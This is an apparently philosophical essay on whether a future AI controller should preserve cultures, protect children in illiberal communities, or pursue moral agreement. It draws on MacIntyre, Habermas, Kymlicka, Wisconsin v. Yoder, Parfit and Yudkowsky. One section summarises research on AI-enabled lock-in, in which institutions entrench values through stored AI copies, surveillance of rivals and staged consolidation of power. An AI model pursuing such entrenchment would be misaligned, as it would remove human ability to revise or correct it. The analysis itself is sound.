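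Even a minimal controller would face this choice, because once Alexander's galleons start carrying people to new territory, on Earth or in space, somebody has to decide who gets it. A controller could share the territory equally among everyone alive and let them use it as they pleased, which would leave the future's variety largely to them. It could instead reserve some for ways of life it considered especially good, which would guard against a universe of paperclips but make it more like a directing controller. Setting aside land for anyone who wanted to live differently would be a modest form of steering, since the controller would not have to decide how they used it.

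## Can a culture stay alive if a controller preserves it?

If a controller set aside land for people who wanted to live differently, it could protect their customs from armies, creditors and mining companies. The result might still resemble a living-history museum, where an actor ploughs with oxen exactly as farmers did in 1830. The actor may plough better than most of those farmers did, but unlike them, he isn't free to buy a better plough.

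### MacIntyre on living traditions

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defined a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument". The argument is partly about what the tradition is for. People on a farm or in a hospital or university keep arguing about what good farming, medicine or education is, and their successors continue the argument. MacIntyre thought a tradition was dying or already dead once its members stopped arguing in this way.

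MacIntyre thought people needed an inherited tradition. "There is no way to possess the virtues except as part of a tradition," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*. A child learns from particular people what courage or honesty requires, and only later knows enough to criticise them.

In a later book, MacIntyre described how a tradition can lose an argument to a rival. Its members may find that, by their own standards, they have stopped making progress on problems they care about. They may solve these problems with new ideas of their own, but if they discover that a rival tradition explains their failure better than they can, they have good reason to join it. MacIntyre changed his own mind in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* describes his move from Marxism to Catholicism.

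### Habermas on guaranteed survival

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued against preserving cultures in an essay in *Multiculturalism*. He was answering the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who had defended Quebec's efforts to keep French alive. Since 1977, Quebec has required most children, including those of French speakers and immigrants, to attend French-language schools. Taylor thought a government could legitimately try to ensure that a French-speaking community would still exist in future generations.

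Habermas agreed that cultures need protection, because people form their identities in them. He accepted that this might require subsidies, public services and some self-government. But he thought the protection was for the members' sake, and he argued that it could not include a guarantee of survival:

1. A culture normally continues by convincing the people who grow up in it to carry it on.
2. They can make it their own only if they are free to say no.
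3. A guarantee of survival would have to hold even if they said no.
4. So a guarantee would take away the freedom that the culture needs in order to continue.

Habermas rejected the comparison between cultures and endangered species because a culture survives only if its members are persuaded that their way of life is worth continuing, whereas conservationists can preserve pandas by breeding them.

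Step 1 is doubtful as a claim about all cultures, since many people have carried on their parents' customs without considering an alternative. Habermas made the stronger claim only about cultures that have become "reflexive", whose members can examine their customs and compare them with others. He thought it applied even to fairly closed groups such as the Amish. If a controller isolated a people so completely that they never heard of anyone else, the argument wouldn't apply to them, but they would be unable to choose their own culture.

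Quebec shows that some compulsion is compatible with a lively culture. Before the 1977 law, most immigrants' children there went to English schools, and now about nine in ten go to French ones. The law took a choice away from parents, but Quebecers still argue constantly about what their culture should be. They can also elect a government that would repeal the law, or they can move to Toronto. Habermas's argument counts against a true guarantee of cultural survival, which no government has been able to give but a controller might.

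### Waldron on mixing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that there are separate cultures to preserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that immersing oneself in the traditional practices of an aboriginal culture today involves "an artificial dislocation from what actually is going on in the world". Trade, conquest and migration have mixed cultures for thousands of years. Waldron thought people need cultural materials, but that these can come from anywhere. Americans have drawn on the Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales, which never belonged to a single culture. The Grimms got some of their German tales from descendants of French Protestants who had fled Louis XIV.

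Waldron also warned that anyone who protects a culture tends to pick one supposedly pure version of it, which makes it harder for the culture to adapt. One example is the Makah, a Native American people in Washington State who claimed a right to hunt whales on cultural grounds, as Winthrop (2002) notes in *Defining a Right to Culture*. In 1999, after about seventy years without whaling, Makah hunters harpooned a grey whale from a canoe and then killed it with a high-powered rifle. Some opponents said the rifle showed the hunt was not traditional. A controller that protected only "authentic" whaling would have to decide whether to allow the rifle, even though the hunters' ancestors had also adopted better tools when they could get them.

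Kymlicka replied that borrowing does not make cultures less distinct. English took thousands of words from French and is still a different language. He also argued that minority rights are meant to let people continue their practices for as long as they wish, not to keep cultures from changing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* distinguishes between preserving a group as a distinct group and preserving the practices that seem central to it at a particular moment. Waldron's warning about purity is mainly an objection to the second. A controller could avoid much of that objection by protecting the Makah's ability to decide about whaling, without taking a position on whether they use rifles.

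### Listed heritage and language nests

UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organisation, adopted a convention in 2003 to safeguard intangible heritage, such as crafts, festivals and oral traditions. The convention describes this heritage as constantly recreated by communities, and it asks governments to involve those communities in protecting it. But only governments can nominate a practice for the convention's lists, which now contain more than 700 entries.

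The folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argued in 2004 that such measures change what they protect, because people start to treat a custom they used to just practice as heritage to manage and display. Critics often complain that listing a custom fixes one version of it or turns it into a show for tourists.

The whirling ceremony of the Mevlevi, a Sufi order in Turkey, has suffered in a similar way. UNESCO, which recognised the ceremony in 2005, says that many performances are now shortened and simplified for tourists. This process began before UNESCO's recognition. The Turkish government closed the order's lodges in 1925 but allowed public performances from the 1950s, so for decades people could watch the dance more easily than they could join the religious community it came from. A controller that judged the Mevlevi by the quality of their dancing might wrongly conclude that it had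 preserved them.

Māori families in New Zealand set out to revive their language by starting with the children. In 1913, about 90% of Māori schoolchildren could speak Māori, but by 1975 fewer than 5% could. The first *kōhanga reo*, or "language nest", opened near Wellington in 1982. In these preschools, older speakers and parents look after children while speaking only Māori. By 1993, there were more than 800 of them, with about 14,500 children. Parents also founded Māori-language schools so that the children could continue. The language had to change to be useful to them, so it gained words such as *rorohiko*, "electric brain", for a computer.

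The revival has only partly succeeded. Enrolment in the language nests had fallen below 10,000 by 2012. The share of Māori who told the census they could hold a conversation in the language fell from about 25% in 1996 to 21% in 2013. The total number of speakers, including people who are not Māori, then grew to about 214,000 in 2023. The decline would probably have been much worse without the language nests, because most fluent speakers in the 1970s were middle-aged or old.

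The New Zealand government paid for much of this, so the Māori case does not show that cultures do better without official help, but it does show how that help can go wrong. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the state, found in 2012 that official funding and regulation had contributed to the decline of the language nests. The rules suited preschools run by qualified teachers better than ones run by families. A benevolent controller with firm ideas about good child care could easily make the same mistake.

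Teaching a language also does not ensure that people use it. The Irish state has taught Irish to nearly all schoolchildren for a century. In the 2022 census, almost 1.9 million people said they could speak it, but only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside education.

### How a controller could hold things steady

Governments and UNESCO can protect a custom for a few decades, but an AI controller might do so for far longer. *Lock-in* means that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the main case that AI could cause this. They assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argued that AGI would make it possible to create institutions that could pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and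 plausibly trillions, of years.

Such an institution would first need a perfect memory. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new cases, but a stored AI could answer questions about them. Computers can also correct copying errors. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of being damaged at a given place, and the computer uses the version found in most copies. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

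A perfect record of an AI's values would not stop the AI from changing as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart an original copy of the AI whenever a hard question arose, tell it the facts and ask for its judgement. The institution could also ask many copies and follow the majority. At the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change the AI's values, but this would end progress in philosophy.

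The institution would also have to stay in power. A dominant institution would have no foreign rivals or ageing leaders, and its machines could watch people closely enough to stop them from building rival forces. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about the institution's memory and defences than about keeping an AI's values from drifting. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

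MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a regime would not need all this at the start. It might secure its power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. After ten stages it would have lasted more than 10,000 years. But the risk of failure also has to fall. If each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the regime would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and would almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved at every stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

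A controller would not have to fix every culture in place. It might lock in only a ban on war. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those that people endorse, such as changes they reach by voting or moral reflection. But MacAskill warns that a world that at first agreed on only a few moral rules could gradually lock in much more.

### Without risks, rivals or death

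MacAskill compares restarting an original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, in place of the Supreme Court. Americans have argued about their constitution for more than two centuries and now read it in ways that would have astonished Madison, who owned slaves. If his ghost had settled every dispute, they would have kept his constitution more faithfully but had much less of a tradition in MacIntyre's sense.

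Even without appointing such a ghost, a controller could weaken a tradition by protecting its members from the consequences of being wrong. MacIntyre's farmers argue about good farming partly because a bad answer ruins the harvest. If a controller fed everyone whatever happened, farmers could still argue about soil and seed, but less would depend on who was right. Other traditions don't depend on this kind of risk. Chess players and poets argue fiercely about questions that have no bearing on whether people eat, and people would still have to decide how to raise children or face death. A secure world would probably favour these traditions over those that grew up around hunger and danger.

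Rival traditions are easier for a controller to provide. It could keep hundreds of them in contact, so that people whose own tradition had failed could find a better one. But it might have to keep its opinions to itself, or people would stop arguing and wait for its verdict.

It seems a culture can be alive without being in danger of dying. English is in no danger, yet its speakers change it every day. Habermas wrote that even a majority culture whose members do not feel threatened stays vital because they freely revise it. On his view, a culture's vitality depends on its members being able to reject it, however unlikely they are to do so.

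Habermas described fundamentalism as an attempt to give a way of life "ultrastability", which so far has always failed because young people can change their minds. A controller could remove that possibility without forbidding anything. MacAskill expects that after AGI, people will be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and probably those of their children. To make a culture last, a controller could give each new generation an unshakeable love of it. It could then safely let everyone leave, like Carlsmith's dictator with his loyal copies. But by Habermas's reasoning, the members would not have been convinced of anything, and the culture would be much more like a preserved species such as the panda.

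### Cultures that are already under pressure

Worries about overprotecting cultures may seem remote to people who are losing theirs. Hundreds of languages are likely to disappear this century even without a controller. The advocacy group Cultural Survival agrees that nobody should freeze a culture, but says the real danger is that "vibrant cultures are being forced out of existence". Schools once punished Māori children for speaking Māori, so their later preference for English was not the free refusal Habermas meant.

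Even without punishment, people can abandon a language that all of them would prefer to keep. Suppose speaking it at home places a burden of 4 on a family, in effort and lost opportunities, and brings a benefit of 10 times the share of other families who speak it. If 30% of them do, the benefit is only 3, so the family stops speaking it. Other families do the same, until nobody speaks it. If everyone had continued, each family would have been better off by 6. No family can keep the language alive alone, so a preschool that raises the share above 40% gives families a choice they did not have before.

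This is a strong reply to the view that respecting people's choices always means leaving cultures alone. Habermas's argument allows for it, since he accepted subsidies and thought indigenous peoples had special claims because of how others had treated them. Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, goes further, arguing against Waldron that preserving a culture can be a duty when it is part of resisting colonialism and racism. That reason applies best to people who preserve their own culture, because a controller that did it for them would be taking over their resistance.

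Even if a controller provided income, translation and schools in every language, some cultures might shrink. *Cultural Success* acknowledges that bringing an excluded group into the wider economy and civic life can make its culture less successful, because exclusion had helped hold the group together. The controller would have to accept the loss or keep people excluded for the sake of their culture. Cohen's reason for keeping valuable things that already exist would support excluding them, but concern for the people themselves would count against it.

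If the controller let some cultures die out, it could still keep thorough records of them. The Wampanoag language of Massachusetts had no speakers for over a century until Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman, began to revive it in 1993. She worked from old letters, land deeds and a Bible that a missionary had printed in 1663 to convert her ancestors, and her daughter grew up speaking the language.

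## What should happen to illiberal communities and their children?

Some cultures that a controller might preserve mistreat their members. A community is *illiberal* if it restricts its members' basic freedoms, for example by punishing doubters, forcing people to marry or keeping girls out of school. A controller that tolerates every community permits oppression inside some of them, but correcting them all would impose a single morality on the world, even if the aim is to protect individuals.

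Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago both rely on people's freedom to leave. If a woman could easily leave a harsh community but stays, she probably has reasons of her own. Political theorists disagree about what makes people free to leave in practice, and about whether that freedom is enough.

### How free must people be to leave?

Chandran Kukathas would require the least of illiberal communities. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes society as a collection of associations, including the state, none of which has the authority to impose its moral views on the others. He argues that people must be free to leave a community whose rules they can't accept in good conscience, but that the community need not teach them about alternatives or make leaving easy. He accepts that this could mean tolerating communities that leave children illiterate or refuse them ordinary medical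 care.

His main reason is that any authority strong enough to stop oppression in every community could itself oppress people, and on a larger scale. This objection applies even more strongly to a controller than to a state. He also denies that people must have considered other ways of living to be free. He imagines Fatima, a Malay fisherman's wife, who has never thought of living differently and has no wish to. In his view, she is free because nobody is forcing her to act against her conscience.

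But if Fatima changed her mind, she would need somewhere to go. Kukathas (2013) notes in *Exit, freedom and gender* that the right to leave depends partly on the surrounding society and on the position of the person who wants to leave.

William Galston, a value pluralist like Berlin, also wants the state to tolerate communities that do not value individual choice, provided their members have a real right to leave. For that, members must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and similar pressure, and be able to manage in at least one other way of life. Legal permission to leave is little use to a twenty-year-old woman who has never handled money and speaks only a language that nobody outside understands.

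These conditions are reasonable, but to enforce them, somebody has to inspect the schools and decide when a strict upbringing becomes brainwashing.

Will Kymlicka, who values culture because it gives people meaningful options, distinguishes *external protections*, which protect a group from outsiders, from *internal restrictions*, which limit members' freedom for the group's sake. A law that stops outsiders from buying up a small people's land is an external protection, while a law that punishes members for changing religion is an internal restriction. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support many external protections and oppose restrictions on members' basic liberties. But he thinks outsiders should usually oppose these restrictions by persuasion and by helping reformers inside the group, using force only against gross abuses such as slavery.

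His distinction is hard to apply to children. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley points out that Kymlicka objects when sects withdraw children from public schools to keep them from being tempted to leave the sect. She replies that all cultural preservation does something like this, because raising a child in any culture instills that culture in the child. She is right that no upbringing is free of influence. But parents limit a child much less by teaching her their own language than by preventing her from learning any other.

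The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she pointed out that girls in many communities get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and learn early that they should obey. A mother who leaves may also lose her children. When a woman can't easily leave, nobody has to make concessions to keep her, so it is harder for her to change the community from inside. Leaving is also a poor remedy for a woman who loves her religion and her family and only wants her husband to stop hitting her.

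Okin therefore doubted that governments should grant special rights to groups that treat women as inferiors. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, thinks it would be impractical and dangerous to make minorities reform first. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. French feminists who saw only subordination had misunderstood them. A controller should take this example as a warning about judging customs from outside. It is a much weaker defence of keeping girls out of school, because a girl who can't read is worse off whatever the custom means to her.

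### Children and the open future

Children are the hardest case because they did not choose their community, and their upbringing affects whether they can ever leave it. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* distinguishes liberals who care most about autonomy from those who care most about toleration, and predicts that they will disagree about whether parents may withdraw their children from state-sponsored education.

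In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an *open future*, meaning that they should reach adulthood with as many opportunities open as possible. Children hold some rights that they can use only as adults, but other people can violate those rights in advance. Someone who sterilises a baby takes away a choice she would have made decades later. Similarly, parents who prepare their daughter for only one way of life have already chosen how she will live as an adult.

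Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that nobody can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for hours a day has less time for gymnastics, and a child who samples ten religions never learns what it is like to grow up inside one. An upbringing meant to preserve every choice therefore also closes off some lives.

This is a good objection to maximising opportunities, but children could still have a weaker right to enough education to live decently in a few other ways. Somebody still has to decide how much education is enough, but leaving children illiterate would violate this right, and parents could give them a thoroughly religious childhood without violating it.

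### Two American cases

Wisconsin once required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers, who belonged to a Christian tradition that keeps apart from modern society, refused to send their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, to school after eighth grade. A county court fined each father five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not compel them to send their children.

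The parents accepted basic schooling, but thought high school encouraged competition and worldly success at the age when children had to learn Amish work and faith. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy their community in the United States. The Court thought one or two more years of school would do little to make Amish children better citizens or more self-sufficient, because they were already learning farming and housekeeping at home.

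Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would be unprepared. The Court called this "highly speculative". Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought the question was close. He cited testimony that the Amish had lost many members, and noted that some of the children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. One child, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against high school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling on her father. He wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear the children of the other two families before excusing them from high school. Asking a fourteen-year-old is better than assuming that she agrees with her parents, although she might not feel free to contradict them in court and her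 opinions would reflect the upbringing in dispute.

The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case. It added that a state which could save a child from her Amish parents would "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child". This is true of the state and would be true of a controller, but it is equally true of the parents, so it does not settle who should have the influence.

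More than fifty years later, the US Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Yoder* to individual lessons. Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into its elementary schools. It first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then ended that option. Muslim and Christian parents sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court ruled six to three that, while the case continued, the county had to notify these parents before the lessons and let them withdraw their children.

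The majority thought the lessons would substantially interfere with the children's religious development. The books presented same-sex weddings as something to celebrate, and if a child said that someone born a girl could not be a boy, the county had suggested that teachers tell the child the comment was hurtful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, saying that the US Supreme Court had never treated mere exposure to contrary ideas as a violation of religious freedom. She thought public schools gave children of all backgrounds a chance to practise living together. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, criticises the majority for saying little about the children's own rights and experiences.

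A controller that taught every child about other ways of life would face the same dispute everywhere. The majority's tests would help a little, since they considered how old the children were and whether the school presented the material neutrally or in a way hostile to their religion. Telling a sixteen-year-old how atheists live is very different from telling a six-year-old that her parents are hateful. But the county thought it was teaching mutual respect, and a controller might be just as confident that it was being neutral.

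In American law, *Yoder* left room for the state to overrule religious parents when a child's health or safety is at risk. In December 2026, the Supreme Court denied a Maine father's request to exempt his son from required vaccines (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*).

### What do the Amish figures show?

Hostetler's fears for the Amish have not come true. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates the Amish population of North America at 421,200, 32% more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. In the 1960s, Hostetler found that 30% left one Pennsylvania church, and another scholar reported losses of up to 50% elsewhere. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* notes that the rate still varies between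 communities.

The Amish keep 85% of their young people, but this doesn't prove either that they are free and happy or that they are trapped. Two communities of 100 young people could each keep 85 for different reasons. In one, everyone can leave easily, and 85 prefer to stay. In the other, only 50 prefer to stay, but 35 of the 50 who would rather leave lack the money, schooling or courage to go.

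The Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, and many teenagers have a period of relative freedom first. But those teenagers usually have only an eighth-grade education, and if they leave after baptism, their church may shun them. A researcher interviewed by Penn State said that even people who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations. They may stay because they still love the people they grew up with, or because they would struggle anywhere else.

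It would be more informative to make leaving easier and see how many still stayed.

### A funded exit at eighteen

Suppose a controller lets a strict religious community called the Valley keep its worship, dress and family customs, but makes two guarantees. From the age of twelve, every child spends an afternoon a week learning about other ways of life from people who live them. At eighteen, everyone can have three years of housing, training and income elsewhere, and may come back at any time. To avoid bribing people to leave, the controller offers the same money to those who stay.

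In the first generation, the guarantees help people who already wanted to leave, such as a girl whose parents have chosen a husband she dislikes. They also help some who stay, because a father who knows his daughter can leave has a reason to let her refuse the marriage.

The parents of the second generation had the offer themselves and stayed or returned. Nearly all their children have an aunt or cousin outside, so leaving is less frightening. The elders may relax some rules to keep the young, perhaps by allowing girls to study longer. But if most of the people who questioned the rules have left, the Valley could instead become stricter.

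By the third generation, the Valley's size depends on its birth rate as much as on how many people leave. The table starts with a generation of 10,000 adults and assumes that everyone who stays marries within the Valley and nobody joins.

| Children per couple | Share who stay | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 21,250 | 45,156 | 95,957 |
| 5 | 60% | 15,000 | 22,500 | 33,750 |
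| 3 | 60% | 9,000 | 8,100 | 7,290 |
| 2 | 60% | 6,000 | 3,600 | 2,160 |

If couples in the Valley have five children each, its population grows as long as more than 40% of the children stay, but if they have two, it shrinks if any leave. A guarantee that applied equally to everyone would therefore favour communities with large families and slowly empty many others, including some that treated their members well.

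The people who left could join other small communities, which would preserve variety, but most would probably join the majority culture, where jobs and partners are easier to find. Few people move from the majority culture into small communities. According to Penn State's interview, researchers found only 154 people who had joined the Amish in seventy or eighty years. The controller could also pay for people to try life in small communities, but it could not make them want to.

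The lessons could also make communities more alike if one controller wrote them all. This danger would be smaller if members of different communities taught about their own lives. But the controller would still choose the teachers, and it would need to speak to children privately to check that the lessons were taking place, which would give it access to every household in the Valley.

Even if the Valley kept its numbers and its customs, its people would each have chosen to accept their duties. Before, they inherited them, as in the Rooted order. If every community had the same guarantees, there would be none left whose members had never considered living differently. The guarantees would therefore make communities more alike, though they would leave room for a great variety of beliefs and customs. That loss seems worth accepting, because it would be wrong to keep a girl ignorant of other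 ways of life so that the world could still contain people who had never heard of them.

### Children in a world of many states

In a world of many states, a community that dislikes one government's schools can sometimes move to another country. During the First World War, the Canadian provinces of Manitoba and Saskatchewan began requiring Mennonites, a religious group related to the Amish, to send their children to English-language schools. In the 1920s, several thousand of the strictest Mennonites moved to Mexico, whose president had promised to let them run their own schools.

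The move preserved their way of life, but it also put their children out of reach of the governments that had insisted on a broader education. Some of their descendants later settled in Bolivia, where a group of men in one colony drugged and raped more than a hundred women and girls between 2005 and 2009. A controller could have protected the victims. Many of them could barely read and spoke only Low German, so they would have found it very hard to leave or to seek help outside.

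But Canada also shows the harm a government can do when it is sure it knows what is good for other people's children. Over more than a century, it placed about 150,000 Indigenous children in residential schools, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages and thousands died. Many of the officials and missionaries responsible believed they were helping. Most of the families had no other country to move to. A single AI controller with the same belief could do this to every small people in the world.

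Having many governments protects only partly against such mistakes, since the United States and Australia also took Indigenous children from their families, but some governments may refuse to join in. Under a controller, the best protection would be for it to guarantee children only safety from violence, basic schooling, some knowledge of other lives, and funding to leave their community and return. Families would then still decide most of a child's upbringing, even if the controller were wrong about what makes a good childhood.

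## Would moral agreement be worth the loss of diversity?

A guarantee that every child will be safe from violence and learn to read is already a moral rule for the whole world. Supporters of moral convergence, in which people or societies that once disagreed come to agree on moral questions, think the world would be better with more such rules. They assume that some moral claims are correct. If slavery is wrong, everyone who approves of it is mistaken, and other people usually suffer for the mistake. Variety of opinion about slavery seems no more worth preserving than variety of opinion about whether cholera spreads through water, since wrong answers to either question ruin lives.

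Mill accepted part of this. In *On Liberty*, he expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by how many important truths nobody contested. To keep people from forgetting the reasons for these truths, he suggested that teachers could find a substitute for real opponents. A classroom debate, for example, could teach students why slavery is wrong without anyone being enslaved.

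### The abolition of slavery

In 1750, slavery was legal in most of the world and almost no government objected to it. Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. The abolition of slavery is about as close as humanity has come to agreeing on a moral question that once divided it, although the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021.

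The abolition of slavery was an enormous gain. Britain's act of 1833 led to freedom for about 800,000 people, and the American Civil War led to freedom for about four million. But abolition also ended some distinctive ways of life. Planters in the Caribbean and the American South had their own manners and code of honour. In the 1840s, King Ghezo of Dahomey, in West Africa, told a British official that the slave trade was the glory of his people, and that mothers sang their children to sleep with songs of triumph over enslaved enemies.

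However, slavery itself had destroyed much diversity. Traders split up families and mixed captives who spoke different languages, and owners gave them new names and often suppressed their religions. Freed people in the United States soon founded their own churches, schools and newspapers. Abolition would have been right whatever its effect on diversity, but even someone who cared only about the number of ways of life would have good reason to favour it.

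Moral argument helped end the British slave trade. In 1792, about 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade, and most of them had no vote. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that economic interest mattered more, because the sugar colonies were losing their importance to Britain. Seymour Drescher replied that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Economic interest did shape the terms on which slavery itself was abolished, since Parliament paid £20 million to slave-owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

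Force was at least as important. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolution in 1791 and founded Haiti. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian ports in 1850, and blockaded Dahomey's coast until King Ghezo signed a treaty against the trade. Britain also justified taking over Lagos as a way to suppress the slave trade.

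A controller in 1750 could have ended slavery a century sooner and spared millions of people if it had opposed slavery, but if it had held the usual opinions of the time, it could have protected slavery indefinitely, with no free Haiti or foreign navy to challenge it. Because governments were independent, Brazil could keep slavery until 1888, but other countries could also turn against it first.

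### Do the best moral theories agree?

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that argument could settle much deeper disagreements. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Roth-Isigkeit's *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion* (2016), that if others hold conflicting views and we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right, we should at least doubt our own view, and we might also have to doubt that anybody could be right. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the possibility of moral progress was a central concern of his work.

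In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to reconcile three theories of what makes an act wrong. In his revised version of Kantianism, everyone should follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. Contractualists favour principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists favour those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

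Parfit argued that everyone has good enough reason to choose the principles that would make things go best, even people who would do better under others. He thought this was true of no other principles, because any alternative would give somebody a strong reason to refuse. If he was right, nobody could reasonably reject the best principles either, and all three theories select the same ones. Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* explains that the resulting "triple theory" counts an act as wrong when principles that pass all three tests forbid it. Parfit concluded that the rival theorists were "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

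Seiriol Morgan (2009), responding to an early version of Parfit's argument, objected that it significantly misrepresents Kant. Parfit also left out act consequentialism, the view that people should always do whatever has the best results, even if it breaks a good rule. Agreement is easier to reach when theories are revised first and those that don't fit are left out. The three theories Parfit compared also all come from modern Western philosophy, so their agreement would not show that Confucian or Catholic ethics agrees with them.

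But even complete success would have threatened diversity less than it seems to, because Parfit's theory is about which acts are wrong. People could accept all of it and still disagree about whether to live in the Open order or the Rooted one.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for an AI to look for agreement that people have not reached yet. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but not give him what he wants. For the same reason, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

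This is more careful than programming an AI with its makers' moral principles. Yudkowsky used slavery to explain why. It once seemed normal to most people, and a practice that is common today may look as bad to our descendants as slavery does to us. An AI that followed present opinion would preserve that practice, and one that followed its programmers' principles might too.

Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might beat a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one, and it would leave options open where people's future choices were unpredictable. Yudkowsky also thought people might like to live under a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, which would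 make the AI a minimal controller. He was still revising the proposal when he published it, and wrote that he might scrap it the next year.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated grid of cells. If the hunter learned everything the scientist knows, he might want the same thing. But it is doubtful that an AI would help the hunter by giving him that.

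The phrase "grown up further together" creates another problem for diversity. Peoples who grew up together for long enough might agree because they had become one people. An AI that acted on this imagined agreement would treat their cultures as already merged. Yudkowsky warned against trusting a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thought different precautions applied to an AI, but Fred would find an AI's claim just as hard to check.

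### A narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to care about getting values exactly right. It starts from the thesis that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity to an expedition looking for a small, distant island.

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires will both want a cure for cancer. Once everyone is rich and healthy, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may disagree about what that is. A life designed purely for pleasure might become constant bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which would have little value to someone who cares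 only about satisfying desires.

Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which minds produce the most of it. Suppose the energy of one star could support 1,000 units of pleasure in one kind of mind or 10 in another. A civilization that filled the galaxy with the second kind might contain no suffering, but it would produce only 1% of the pleasure it could have.

That conclusion depends on value growing in proportion to the resources people use. If a peaceful, varied world on one planet already has most of the value anyone could want, a much wider range of futures would also have most of that value. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some moral views are this easy to satisfy, and they are very uncertain about which view is correct.

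MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people will both find the correct moral view and act on it. If moral truths exist whatever anyone wants, they may seem so strange that people learn them and ignore them. If no such truths exist, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to converge. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because they think shared human preferences are much too weak to pick out a single narrow target. His AI might find that people agree on avoiding disasters but agree very little on what to do with a galaxy.

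MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. People with ordinary tastes could keep the Milky Way while utilitarians took the other galaxies, and both might get nearly everything they wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a shared society where everyone is both blissful and wise. But two groups that each want the universe to worship their own god would have little to offer each other. Threats could also ruin trade, for example if someone who does not care about animals threatened to torture them to extract resources from someone who does.

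Taking all this into account, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from below 1%. Nobody can check these estimates, but the increase shows that he considers trade a real improvement on hoping for agreement.

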